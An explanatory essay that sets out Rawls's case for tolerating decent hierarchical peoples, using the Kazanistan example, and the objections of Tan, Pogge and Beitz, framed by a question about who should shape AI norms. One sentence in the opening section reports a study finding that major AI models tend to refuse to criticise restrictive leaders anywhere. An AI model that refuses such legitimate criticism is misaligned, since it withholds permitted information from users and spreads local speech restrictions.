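# Rawls's toleration of decent hierarchical peoples, its cosmopolitan critics, and who should shape AI norms

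## What is a decent hierarchical people, and what does tolerating one require?

A decent hierarchical people is a non-liberal society that lives in peace with its neighbours, secures a short list of human rights and consults its members through the groups they belong to. The term comes from *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls's book on the rules that should hold between societies. Rawls, an American philosopher, was one of the leading liberal theorists of justice of the twentieth century. He surprised many liberals by concluding that liberal societies should accept decent hierarchical peoples as equal members of international society and should not press them to become liberal. Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and Kok-Chor Tan objected that this protects peoples at the expense of the individuals who live in them.

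A similar dispute now arises over artificial intelligence. If societies disagree about how AI systems should behave, should non-liberal societies have a say, and how would that affect the people who live in them? Rawls did not discuss AI, so any answer that draws on him has to extend his theory.

AI norms are the rules and priorities that decide what an AI system says, refuses and does. The companies that build the systems currently write most of these norms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, which separates hard rules that users and developers cannot override from defaults that they can. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose changes, the company takes public feedback, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues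 (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, concede that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions. Governments have begun to ask for their own norms. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was building a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, to suit the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. Such norms are local because they govern systems used within one society, while shared norms govern systems used in all societies. For example, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists red lines for every deployment, including a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. Local norms may spread beyond the society they were written for. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*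 (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders anywhere in the world.

### The original position and its two levels

Rawls derives the rules between societies from the original position, a thought experiment he first used for justice inside a single society. In it, representatives choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning that they don't know facts that would bias their choice. Rawls conjectures that if the conditions of the choice are fair, reasonable people can support the resulting principles. They still have to check those principles against their own considered judgments, because nothing guarantees that the set-up is right (p. 30).

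At the first level, the representatives act for the citizens of one liberal society, which Rawls treats as closed, so people enter only by birth and leave only by death (p. 26). The representatives choose principles for its basic structure, meaning its main political and social institutions. Each tries to do the best for the citizens they represent, and all bargain from the same position. The veil hides the citizens' comprehensive doctrines, the religious, philosophical or moral outlooks that cover much of life, not only politics. Citizens of a free society will go on disagreeing about such doctrines, so principles they can all endorse cannot rest on any one doctrine (pp. 31–32).

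At the second level the representatives act for whole peoples, not individual persons. Behind this veil they do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development. They do know that they act for liberal societies, in conditions good enough for constitutional democracy (pp. 32–33). They compare only different readings of eight familiar principles of international conduct (p. 40), whereas representatives of citizens weigh liberal principles against rivals such as utilitarianism, the doctrine that institutions should produce the greatest total or average welfare. Utilitarianism is not a candidate at this level because no people would accept losses to itself for the sake of larger gains to other peoples (p. 60).

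Under the eight principles (p. 37), peoples respect one another's freedom and independence, keep their treaties, and are equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They do not intervene in one another's affairs. They may go to war only in self-defence, and they must observe limits on how they fight. They honour human rights. They also assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime, a duty that Rawls marks as especially controversial. He admits that the list is incomplete and that some items need qualifying. The rule against intervention, for instance, has exceptions for aggressive states and grave violations of human rights.

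The immediate reason peoples sit at the second level is that Rawls set out to ask what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal people should follow (p. 83). Samuel Freeman's chapter "The Law of Peoples" in *Rawls* (2007) likewise says that Rawls asks how peoples should treat one another and does not directly address what individuals worldwide owe one another, whatever their society.

Rawls also uses "people" in a specific sense. A liberal people, as he describes it, has a government that answers to its citizens, "common sympathies" that make them want to live under the same government, and a moral character (pp. 23–25). The sympathies need not come from a shared language or ancestry; Freeman suggests that in the United States, attachment to one constitution and political culture may be enough. The moral character separates a people from a state. In the traditional picture, states pursue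 power and wealth, and they may go to war when it suits their interests and do as they like with their own populations. Rawls denies states the last two powers (pp. 25–27). A people also has interests, in its territory, security and institutions, and it wants other peoples to respect it as an equal. Unlike a state, it is ready to give them the same respect (pp. 34–35).

After running the second level with liberal societies only, Rawls runs it again with representatives of decent hierarchical peoples and argues that they would adopt the same eight principles. They have no aggressive aims, so they can accept an equal starting position as fair. They want to protect the human rights and the good of those they represent, to keep their independence, to trade, and to count on help in time of need (p. 69). Rawls does not run the first level for them, so the members of a decent society never get an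 original position of their own. A choice among equals is a liberal way of settling a society's own institutions, and a decent hierarchical people does not regard its members as equal citizens in that sense (p. 70).

### Five types of society

Rawls divides domestic societies into five types (pp. 4, 63). The first is reasonable liberal peoples and the second is decent peoples. He calls both well-ordered, and together they make up the Society of Peoples, whose members follow the Law of Peoples in dealing with each other. Decent hierarchical peoples are the only kind of decent people he describes, though he leaves room for others.

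The remaining three types are not well-ordered. An outlaw state refuses to comply with the Law of Peoples and treats its own advantage as a good enough reason for war. A state that threatens none of its neighbours is still an outlaw if it violates the human rights of a minority as a matter of policy (p. 90). Burdened societies are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, skills and often the material means to become well-ordered, and well-ordered peoples owe them assistance until they can manage their own affairs (pp. 106, 111). A benevolent absolutism honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions.

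Of these, the benevolent absolutism is the most useful for understanding decency. Such a regime may be peaceful, and Rawls grants it the right to defend itself against invasion (p. 92). His descriptions of its record differ slightly, since it honours "human rights" on one page (p. 4) and "most human rights" on another (p. 63). If the more generous description is right, it is excluded from the Society of Peoples only because its rulers do not consult anybody.

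### The criteria of decency

Rawls calls a decent hierarchical society associationist. In public life it treats people first as members of groups, and its legal system gives each group a representative body (p. 64). It may be religious or secular. To count as decent, it must meet two criteria, the second of which has three parts.

The first criterion is that the society has no aggressive aims and pursues its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. A religion or philosophy may shape its government and social policy, but the society respects the political and social order of other societies. If it seeks wider influence, it does so in ways compatible with their independence and with the religious and civil liberties of their members (p. 64). Rawls means to contrast such a society with the leading European states during the wars of religion in the sixteenth and seventeenth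 centuries.

The second criterion concerns conduct at home. Its first part is that the legal system secures human rights for all members of the people. Rawls names four (p. 65):

- a right to life, which includes the means of subsistence and security;
- a right to liberty, which means freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, together with enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
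- a right to personal property;
- a right to formal equality, so that the law treats similar cases similarly.

He introduces the four with the word "among", and he later also mentions the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide (p. 79). The list is still short, and it includes neither a right to vote nor equal liberty of conscience. One religion may dominate the government, and members of other faiths, though free to worship, may be barred from certain positions (p. 65, note 2).

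Rawls treats these rights as necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation. Where rulers regularly violate them, he argues, there is only command by force, as in a slave economy (p. 68). He does not ground the rights in a doctrine about human nature or the equal worth of persons in the eyes of God, because many decent peoples might reject such a doctrine as liberal or Western.

The second part is that the law imposes genuine moral duties and obligations on everyone in the territory. Members must be able to see these duties as fitting their society's common good idea of justice, its conception of what is owed to all its members, and not as orders they obey out of fear (pp. 65–66). They can recognise these duties as responsible members of their groups, even if they do not think of themselves as equal citizens.

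The third part requires judges and other officials to believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the common good idea of justice guides the law. Rawls adapts this condition from *A Theory of Law* (1984) by the legal philosopher Philip Soper. For Rawls, officials show their good faith by being willing to defend the law's requirements in public, with the courts as a forum (pp. 66–67). An official who sincerely believed that the law protects everyone while the state systematically violated human rights would fail the condition, because that belief would be unreasonable.

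Rawls sets out and explains these criteria without deducing them from a definition of decency. He leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance, and conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society, though not all, will think it does (p. 67).

### The consultation hierarchy

A decent hierarchical people is defined partly by its consultation hierarchy, a family of representative bodies through which the groups of a society are heard before its rulers decide. Every person belongs to a group, and every group has a body that represents it (pp. 71–72). Rawls describes these bodies as elected in a later summary (p. 88), but his fuller account does not explicitly say that they must be.

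The procedure gives members more than a right to petition. At some point in it, often when a group selects its representatives, they have the right to express political dissent, and the government must take the dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials may not refuse to listen on the ground that the dissenters are incompetent or cannot understand, since that would make the regime paternalistic. Dissenters who are dissatisfied with the reply may protest again if they explain why, and they should then receive a fuller reply (p. 72). However, dissent must stay within the basic framework of the society's common good idea of justice, which is a considerable limit.

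Rawls offers one justification that a society might hold for representing groups instead of giving each person a vote, which he takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Citizens who vote as individuals, the argument goes, tend to focus on their private economic concerns and let the bonds of community weaken, whereas people who vote as members of an estate, a corporation or an association keep the broader interests of political life in view (p. 73). Rawls does not hold this view himself, but presents it as a coherent reason for arrangements that a liberal would not choose.

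A society may have a common aim, something it tries to achieve as a whole, but its rulers may pursue that aim only as far as the steps of consultation allow (p. 71). Where a group such as women has long suffered oppression amounting to a violation of human rights, one remedy is to choose a majority of the members of its representative body from among those whose rights the society violated (p. 75). Because religious freedom may be unequal, the society must also permit emigration and help those who want to leave (p. 74).

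### Kazanistan

Rawls imagines a Muslim society, Kazanistan, to show that these conditions can fit together (pp. 75–78). Kazanistan does not separate church and state. Islam is privileged, and only Muslims can hold the higher political and judicial offices, so they control the main lines of domestic and foreign policy. Members of other religions may practise their faith without fear and keep most of their civic rights. Rawls calls their exclusion from higher office a fundamental difference from a liberal democracy, where every office is in principle open to each citizen.

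In other respects the minorities do well. The government encourages other religions to flourish culturally, and non-Muslims may serve in the armed forces, including in senior commands. The rulers have not sought an empire, partly because Kazanistan's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle rather than a military one. The rulers also believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country of their birth and will stay loyal unless it treats them unfairly. Rawls cites the Ottoman Empire as a historical precedent, because it tolerated Jews and Christians and even invited them to its capital (p. 76, note 17).

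Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy meets six guidelines "quite closely" (p. 77):

1. The rulers must consult all groups.
2. Each member of the people must belong to a group.
3. The body that represents a group must contain at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views and claims of every body they have consulted. If called upon, judges and other officials must explain and justify the decision.
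5. The decision should follow a conception of Kazanistan's special priorities, such as establishing a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the society should state the fair terms of that cooperation explicitly.

Under the fourth guideline, the bodies may influence the outcome and the rulers owe them reasons, but none of the six guidelines gives any body a veto. The fifth makes the majority's religion part of the standard by which the rulers decide. Rawls expects non-Muslims to care less than Muslims do about some of the priorities, but conjectures that they will still understand these priorities and regard them as significant.

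Representatives meet government members in assemblies, where they raise objections and the government has to answer. Rawls imagines that such dissent has already led to important reforms in the rights and role of women in Kazanistan, after the judiciary agreed that existing norms could not be squared with the society's own idea of the common good (p. 78). The example shows only that reform from inside a non-liberal tradition can be coherently imagined, since Rawls made up the dissenters, the judges and the result. He does not hold that the country is perfectly just. His argument also does not assume that any decent people exists today (p. 75).

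### What toleration demands

For Rawls, tolerating a decent people requires more than putting up with it. Liberal peoples must refrain from military, economic or diplomatic sanctions meant to make it change its ways, and must also recognise it as an equal participating member, in good standing, of the Society of Peoples (p. 59). Membership brings rights and obligations. Liberal peoples must cooperate with the decent people and assist it if need be. Each side also owes the other a duty of civility, which requires it to give reasons for its actions that suit a society of different peoples and do not simply assume the truth of its own religion or philosophy.

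Other peoples owe a benevolent absolutism at most the first half of toleration. On Rawls's account, a regime that fulfils human rights is already safe from justified sanctions and forceful intervention (p. 80), so other peoples should leave a benevolent absolutism alone if it honours all of those rights. They need not treat it as a member in good standing, because it is not well-ordered. By consulting its members, a decent people therefore gains mainly the second half of toleration, a recognised place among the peoples that accept common rules.

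Rawls says that liberal peoples who tolerate decent societies still have a right to criticize them, and that such objections will continue, whether they rest on liberal political ideas or on religious and philosophical doctrines (p. 84). But he rules out turning moral disapproval into official pressure.

The rule covers rewards as well as penalties (pp. 84–85). An organisation of liberal and decent peoples, such as an ideal version of the United Nations, should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because that would set them against one another. A liberal government should not offer subsidies for that purpose as part of its foreign policy either. A decent people may itself ask a body like the International Monetary Fund for money to liberalise, and the request should be treated like any other loan request. Rawls notes that the actual Fund often attaches political conditions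 to its loans, including some that seem to require moves towards liberal democracy. Private persons may still raise private funds to encourage a decent society to become more liberal, for example through a foundation in a liberal country.

These rules require other societies to respect a people's standing even when its members lack liberal rights. Many liberals start instead from the standing of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes a tension in the liberal tradition, which grants equal moral consideration to every human being but has usually applied its guarantees of equality only within the borders of a state. Liberal cosmopolitanism resolves this tension in favour of the individual. Freeman defines it as the view that all persons have equal moral status and that social arrangements must be justifiable to everyone in the world. Its main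 proponents infer that every person, whether in Kazanistan or Canada, is owed the same basic rights and liberties, and that an egalitarian principle should govern the global distribution of wealth.

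## Does toleration of illiberal religions at home support toleration of illiberal peoples abroad?

Rawls begins his case for tolerating decent peoples with an analogy to religious toleration in a liberal society. A liberal state does not force a church to run itself democratically, so he argues that a liberal people should not insist that every other society govern itself democratically. If the analogy holds, toleration abroad follows from a principle liberals already accept at home. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, replies that liberals at home tolerate illiberal outlooks but not illiberal government, so the analogy extends toleration from outlooks to governments.

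### The analogy step by step

The domestic half of the analogy comes from Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he asks how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and philosophy can share a just and stable society. He answers that they can agree on principles for their political institutions while supporting those principles for different reasons. Liberalism in this sense covers only political life. It gives every citizen the same basic rights but does not require churches or families to organise themselves on liberal lines.

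Rawls extends the idea to peoples in three steps:

1. A liberal society respects its citizens' comprehensive doctrines, as long as citizens pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice (p. 59).
2. Peoples differ from one another much as citizens do. They have different institutions, languages, religions and histories, and these differences parallel the pluralism of a single free society (pp. 54–55).
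3. A liberal people should therefore tolerate a non-liberal society, as long as its institutions meet certain conditions of right and justice and lead its people to honour a just law among peoples (pp. 59–60).

Rawls's condition for tolerating citizens' doctrines is that they be pursued within liberal institutions, whereas to be tolerated a society needs only decent institutions and good conduct towards other peoples. He concludes that requiring all societies to be liberal would fail to show due toleration for other acceptable ways of ordering a society. He adds in brackets that he assumes such ways exist.

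Rawls also considers an opponent who draws the opposite conclusion (p. 60). The opponent says that liberals disagree about which version of liberalism is best, but all agree that non-liberal societies fail to treat people as truly free and equal. The opponent infers that such societies are always open to some kind of sanction, and that liberal foreign policy should gradually make the whole world liberal. Rawls objects to this inference because, he says, nobody can know that non-liberal societies are proper targets for sanctions before working out a reasonable law among peoples. This is a fair answer to someone who treats sanctions as obviously justified, but it does not yet show that decent peoples should have equal standing.

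Rawls also uses religious bodies to answer a different worry, that it is inconsistent to treat societies as equals if they do not treat their own members as equals (pp. 69–70). He replies that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on policy, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. Universities can also be equals, even if one lets undergraduates vote for its president and another chooses its president by consulting recognised groups. These examples show that equality between bodies does not depend on equality within them. But the churches and universities all operate under a state that guarantees their members' rights, and no such state governs the Society of Peoples.

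### Public reason among peoples

The duty of civility between peoples rests on Rawls's idea of public reason, the reasoning people should use when they decide basic political questions together. Inside a liberal society, judges, legislators and candidates for office should explain their positions in terms of a political conception of justice, without relying on the truth of a religion or philosophy (pp. 55–56). Ordinary citizens should ask which laws they would think most reasonable to enact if they were legislators. Rawls considers this only a moral duty, because a legal one would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

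Public reason has the same structure among peoples as among citizens. Officials should follow the Law of Peoples and explain to other peoples why they are pursuing or revising a foreign policy. A people that proposes a rule must think that other peoples can reasonably accept it, a test Rawls calls the criterion of reciprocity (p. 57). For example, Kazanistan could not defend a trade rule by citing scripture, nor could a liberal people defend one by citing John Stuart Mill's philosophy.

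But the international version excludes more than the domestic one. Williams (2017), in *War and Global Public Reason*, points out that officials may not appeal to the freedom and equality of persons, because decent peoples need not accept that idea. The equality of citizens, which is common ground at home, has the status of a sectarian belief between peoples. Rawls describes Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all human beings are born free and equal, as a liberal aspiration (p. 80, note 23).

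Williams thinks Rawls's criteria allow a decent people to deny women the vote. Officials of a liberal people may tell such a people that equality would serve its own interests, but not that it is mistaken about the moral worth of its women.

Williams, who opposes public reason theories generally, thinks this restriction makes some urgent questions unanswerable. To judge whether a war is proportionate, governments have to weigh civilian deaths against the good the war would do, and he argues that they cannot do this while staying neutral on whether all lives matter equally. His argument relies on a harsh reading of decency, under which a decent people could punish the murder of privileged members more severely than the murder of others. Rawls's right to formal equality seems to forbid this, but Williams answers that each society must decide which cases the law should treat alike, since otherwise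 the right would lead directly to equal liberal citizenship. That does not seem to follow, because a society could give every murder victim the same legal protection without giving everyone a vote. Whoever is right about this, public reason among peoples still excludes equal citizenship, and that exclusion matters more for the analogy.

### Between the reasonable and the fully unreasonable

Rawls requires only that the doctrines of decent peoples not be "fully unreasonable", and he does not claim that they are reasonable. He distinguishes doctrines by how far they support liberty of conscience, the freedom to hold and practise one's own beliefs (p. 74). A fully reasonable doctrine supports full and equal liberty of conscience, and a fully unreasonable one denies it entirely. Many traditional doctrines, including Kazanistan's official doctrine, fall in between because they allow some liberty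 of conscience but not equally to everyone.

Rawls does not extend this middle ground to citizens who make political demands at home. In the essay on public reason that accompanies *The Law of Peoples*, he says that a comprehensive doctrine is not reasonable if it cannot support a democratic society (pp. 172–173). He acknowledged applying a looser standard abroad in "The Law of Peoples", the 1993 essay he later rewrote as the book, where he remarked that the criteria of reasonableness relax as toleration extends further.

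A defender of Rawls might say that liberal states already tolerate many unreasonable people. Kelly and McPherson (2001), in *On tolerating the unreasonable*, argue that a just society must include people whose moral or philosophical views are unreasonable, provided that they are politically reasonable. This widens toleration at home considerably, but the proviso is a problem for the analogy with toleration abroad. Someone who believes that women are unfit for authority, yet accepts their equal right to vote and stand for office, could pass the political test, but a government that wrote the same belief into law would fail it if liberals judged that government as they judge their fellow citizens.

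### A church and a state that exclude women

Tan raised this difficulty before the book appeared, in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998), a reply to the 1993 essay. His doctoral thesis, *Toleration, Diversity and Global Justice*, contains a version of the paper, and there he calls the comparison between doctrines and societies "a deeply flawed analogy".

Tan's reason is that liberals try to be neutral between their citizens' ideas of a good life. They cannot also be neutral about how to organise the state, because people can freely pursue different ideas of a good life only under certain political institutions. A liberal who was indifferent between forms of government, he argues, would be giving up the institutions that make neutrality between religions possible.

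Suppose a church in a liberal country ordains only men. The state permits this, and a woman the church turns away is still a full citizen who can vote, run for parliament and take the state to court. She can also leave the church without losing her nationality, whereas leaving a country is much harder. Now suppose the church asks parliament to reserve public offices for men, on the same theological grounds. A liberal state would have to refuse, because granting the request would take away rights that belong to every citizen.

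Liberals tolerate the church's rule about its own priests but reject its demand that parliament bar women from office. A state that bars women from office has done what the church demanded, so the demand is the right domestic comparison for it. Rawls's criteria do not clearly exclude such a state from the Society of Peoples. None of the four human rights he names includes a right to hold office, and Kazanistan bars people from high office because of their religion.

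Tan concludes that Rawls extends toleration further between societies than within a liberal one, where it covers non-liberal views about matters outside politics but not non-liberal politics. Rawls would need a separate reason to tolerate non-liberal politics abroad. In 1993 Rawls said that a law of peoples that treated all persons as free and equal would have too narrow a basis. Tan asks why this should count as a fault, since liberals do not widen the basis of justice at home to satisfy citizens who want an illiberal constitution. Tan argues that if liberals widen it abroad only because many societies are illiberal, they make the political compromise Rawls said he wanted to avoid.

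Tan also replies that it is Rawls who begs the question. A theory of international justice is supposed to tell liberals which societies to tolerate, so they cannot decide beforehand that decent peoples must be tolerated and then reject stricter principles because decent peoples would not meet them. Tan notes that Beitz had similarly worried that Rawls gives too much weight to an understanding of toleration that comes before the theory.

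The practical difference between home and abroad does not make the analogy work. No state can legislate for another country, and Tan accepts that a war to impose liberal democratic rights would hardly ever be proportionate. But Rawls wants liberal peoples to recognise decent peoples as equals because justice requires it, not because intervention would be disproportionate. Tan observes that people who put up with something only because they cannot change it ought to be ready to act when the obstacle disappears, and Rawls does not want liberal peoples to take that attitude towards decent ones.

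Tan overstates how much Rawls forbids when he writes that, on Rawls's view, there is no moral basis for criticising decent peoples. Rawls concedes that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by liberal principles (p. 62), and he lets liberals say so. Tan and Rawls disagree mainly about official standing and official pressure. Tan would withhold membership in good standing from decent peoples and let governments encourage reform through negotiation, trade incentives and cultural exchange. Rawls would grant them membership and rule out such incentives.

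In 1998 Tan went further and traced the problem to political liberalism's own idea of toleration. He thinks political liberals give too little weight to individual liberty even within their own societies, because they confine the ideal of autonomy to public life and leave churches and families alone. Many liberals will disagree, but they can still accept his objection to the analogy, because someone who thinks a church should be free to ordain only men can consistently deny that a state should be free to appoint only men.

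### Is the liberal benchmark fair?

The philosophers Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney have made versions of another objection, that decent peoples must, by Rawls's own reasoning, oppress their members. In *Political Liberalism* Rawls held that a society can remain united around one comprehensive doctrine only if the state uses its power oppressively. Decent peoples have religious minorities and dissenters, yet their common good idea of justice rests at least partly on a comprehensive doctrine. So they seem to stay united through oppression, and if they do, they hardly deserve respect.

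Maffettone (2015), in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, answers that this objection relies on a liberal benchmark. Most laws limit differences between people, so that alone cannot make a law oppressive. To call a use of power oppressive, critics need an account of how a state should use its power, which they get from a conception of justice. In a liberal democracy, the state cannot keep everyone loyal to one doctrine without violating the liberties that liberal justice guarantees. Critics who apply those liberties to a decent people have assumed that every society should be liberal, when they set out to answer whether liberals should tolerate a society that is not.

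Maffettone adds that pluralism in a decent society may differ from pluralism in a liberal one. Rawls attributes the deep disagreements of liberal societies to their free institutions, so people who grow up under decent institutions might disagree less about religion and morality. This is a conjecture, and even if it is right, people may disagree less because their institutions give them less freedom to hear and voice other views, which a liberal critic would count against the society.

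The benchmark argument would be much less effective against Tan, and Maffettone does not use it against him. Maffettone mentions the objection to the analogy, sets it aside and refers readers to Thomas Porter for an answer. Tan complains that Rawls is inconsistent, and a liberal benchmark is the right one for testing that complaint. Rawls says he is extending a liberal conception of justice from one society to the Society of Peoples (p. 55), so a critic may ask whether he has extended it faithfully.

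Liberals say that a state wrongs a woman when it bars her from office. Her rulers say that the law gives her the role that suits her and looks after her interests. Maffettone is right that liberals cannot settle this disagreement by defining oppression as the absence of liberal rights, but his benchmark argument gives them no reason to stop believing that she has those rights. He asks why liberals should not simply hold that all societies ought to be liberal, and answers that two liberal commitments conflict. Her exclusion is unjust under a liberal conception of justice, but under a liberal view of political justification, liberals should respect some societies that practise it. He does not try to say which commitment should prevail.

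### To whom do liberals owe a justification?

In *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, Porter (2012) rebuilds the analogy on that liberal view of justification. Porter argues that Rawls was following a general rule: liberals owe a justification to those who comply with the liberal principles that apply to them, and if some of these people cannot accept a fully liberal justification, liberals should look for one that those people can accept. Critics usually suppose instead that Rawls first decided which societies deserve toleration and then looked for principles those societies could accept.

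This rule covers a religious believer who obeys a liberal constitution but rejects liberal philosophy. It also covers a decent people that follows the Law of Peoples but rejects liberal ideas about equality. Both comply, so it no longer matters that one has a religion and the other a government. Porter can therefore explain why public reason among peoples leaves out the equality of persons. Decent peoples can follow the eight principles without believing that persons are equal, so liberals should defend those principles on other grounds.

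Porter's rule answers Tan only if the Law of Peoples contains all the liberal principles that apply to a foreign government. In that case, a decent people complies with those principles, and liberals owe it a justification. Cosmopolitans believe that every government must also respect equal rights to vote and hold office. If they are right, a decent people does not comply, and Porter's rule does not entitle it to a justification.

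The rule also does not specify who must receive the justification. Inside a liberal society, the individuals who will live under the terms must accept them. Blake (2002), in *Toleration and Reciprocity*, argues that reciprocal agreement at home therefore produces both stability and respect for individual moral agency, but that between states one has to choose between those values. A liberal people and Kazanistan might agree on terms that both find fair, and the agreement might keep the peace. But a Christian in Kazanistan who wants to become a judge would still have only the explanation that the rulers give in the name of the common good. By contrast, a woman in a liberal society whose church refuses to ordain her can appeal to a state that must justify its laws to her as an equal citizen.

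The analogy therefore supports only part of Rawls's conclusion. It gives liberals good reason to negotiate with decent peoples on equal terms, to offer them arguments that do not presuppose liberalism, and not to exclude them from common decisions merely because they are hierarchical. It does not show that liberal governments should accept a state as a member in full good standing when it bars women or religious minorities from office, because liberals never grant a church that kind of power over citizens. Rawls has other arguments for accepting such states, including the value of a people's self-determination and the resentment that denying them respect would cause (pp. 61–62). He also needs to explain why the agreement of peoples should count in place of the agreement of their individual members.

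## Why should peoples rather than persons be represented?

Rawls could have given a representative to every person in the world instead of to every people, an arrangement known as the global original position. Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Pogge, in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), and others had proposed versions of it before he wrote *The Law of Peoples*. Rawls says he rejects it because it takes for granted that only liberal societies are acceptable (pp. 82–83). The choice matters because representatives of persons would probably agree on rules that Kazanistan could meet only by opening its high offices to everyone.

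### What would representatives of persons choose?

In a global original position, the veil hides each person's society as well as their sex, religion, talents and wealth. The parties treat all human beings as having two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form a view of what makes a life good. As Rawls describes the proposal, parties reasoning as they do in the domestic case would first give all persons equal basic rights and liberties (p. 82).

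He does not spell out that reasoning for the whole world, but Kazanistan could illustrate it. Suppose the parties are deciding whether a society may reserve its high offices for members of one religion. A party might represent a Muslim in Kazanistan, who would face less competition for office, or a Christian there, who could never become a judge. Equal liberties would cost the Muslim only a privilege, since she could still worship, vote and stand for office, whereas Kazanistan's rules exclude the Christian from high office entirely. A party who does not know which of them she represents will therefore prefer equal liberties. Rawls made much the same argument about domestic justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he said that the parties would not gamble with freedom of religion.

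This conclusion depends on what the parties assume people want. Rawls has them count primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, because citizens need these whatever else they care about. A devout Muslim might care more about living under a government that honours her faith than about having an equal vote, but the veil of ignorance hides that preference from the parties. Anyone who thinks the preference should count has a reason to distrust the global original position.

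The main reason for hiding people's nationality is that nobody chooses where to be born. Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, says that Americans need to justify to a Mexican why merely being born on the other side of a border entitles them to much better prospects. He finds this difference no less arbitrary than sex, skin colour or parents' wealth. Nobody has to justify being born in Kansas rather than Iowa, because it hardly affects a person's prospects. If the veil should hide a person's sex and family wealth, it is hard to see why it should not also hide their country.

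Rawls's second level also leaves the members of outlaw states, burdened societies and benevolent absolutisms without a representative, because only liberal and decent peoples have one. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, adds that Rawls never settles which groups count as peoples, or whether a person can belong to more than one. Pogge mentions the Kurds, the Chechens, the Maori and the Sami, among others. A Sami in northern Norway might have a representative as a Norwegian, as a Sami or as both, whereas in a global original position she would have one as a person.

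### Pogge's charge of incoherence

Normative individualism is the view that only the interests of individual human beings count morally. According to Pogge, Rawls accepts this view within a society but rejects it between societies. In the domestic theory, the parties protect citizens' interests in exercising their moral powers and pursuing their own idea of a good life. A church or other association matters only because individuals choose it and identify with it. In the international theory, the parties protect a people's interests in independence, equality and stable liberal or decent institutions. Pogge calls this "an undefended and dramatic asymmetry".

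Pogge had already illustrated the problem in 1994. He supposes that the parties who choose principles for one society learn that a delegate will later represent it when peoples agree on the rules between them, and he asks what instructions they would give her. They would tell her to protect just institutions at home. But they wanted those institutions for the sake of the individuals they represent, so they would also tell her to consider how each proposed rule would affect those individuals in other ways, such as through their society's wealth. Rawls's delegate ignores these other effects. The example is effective because it relies only on Rawls's own domestic theory.

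Rawls leaves individual interests out because he wants terms that decent peoples can also accept. Pogge replies that this does not explain the omission. Rawls says that the representatives of decent societies try to protect "the human rights and the good of the people they represent" (p. 69), and liberal societies care about the well-being of their citizens too. So the representatives of both could give weight at least to the individual interests that both kinds of society recognise.

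Even a very small weight would change the outcome, as Pogge showed with a proposal for a global tax on natural resources. Peoples would pay the tax on the resources they extract, and the money would go to the world's poor. He suggested raising up to 1 per cent of world product, or about $270 billion a year at the time. A $2 charge on each barrel of crude oil would have raised about a sixth of that.

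Pogge asks whether a delegate who does not know if her people is rich or poor would accept the tax. Extra income does more for a poor people than for a rich one, so the tax would raise her people's standard of living more if it is poor than it would lower it if it is rich. The gain is still larger than the loss however small a weight she gives living standards compared with just institutions, because the same weight applies to both. To make her indifferent, Rawls has to assume that her people does not care at all about its standard of living beyond what just institutions require.

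This argument keeps peoples as the parties, a premise Pogge accepted provisionally, so it shows that Rawls could take more account of individuals without giving each of them a representative. The change would help the poor more than someone with unequal rights. Kazanistan's delegate would presumably describe the good of its Christians as Kazanistan understands it, since Rawls requires a decent society's law to consider only "what it sees as" everyone's fundamental interests (p. 67). A delegate who followed that understanding would not ask for Christian judges. To protect a Christian who wants to be a judge, critics need a representative who acts for her as an individual.

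### Do peoples have interests of their own?

Beitz questions whether a people's interests should count separately from those of its members. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, considers Rawls's theory a powerful challenge to cosmopolitanism. He thinks the two differ mainly because Rawls tends to treat societies as moral agents, with their own interests and the capacity to bear responsibility over time. Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, quotes Beitz's complaint that Rawls lets the "fundamental corporate interests" of peoples (their interests as collective bodies) determine the principles of international conduct, when the interests of their individual members should do so.

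The interests of a people and its members often coincide, since an invasion harms both, but they can also conflict. Kazanistan's interest in independence includes freedom from foreign pressure to change its constitution, but a Christian there who wants to be a judge might benefit from that pressure. A theorist who starts from persons has to work out how much their society's independence is worth to each of them, including this Christian. Rawls's representatives of peoples treat independence as a fundamental interest from the start.

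Beitz also thinks that Rawls argues in a circle. As Jenkins reports the charge, Rawls needs to show that peoples matter in their own right, which is a separate issue from how far liberals should tolerate non-liberal cultures. Instead, Rawls assumes that liberals should be generous to such cultures and uses this assumption to justify representing peoples. The agreement of those peoples' representatives then cannot independently support toleration, because Rawls designed the procedure to accommodate them. Beitz does not doubt that there are reasons for toleration, but he wants them to come from within the theory.

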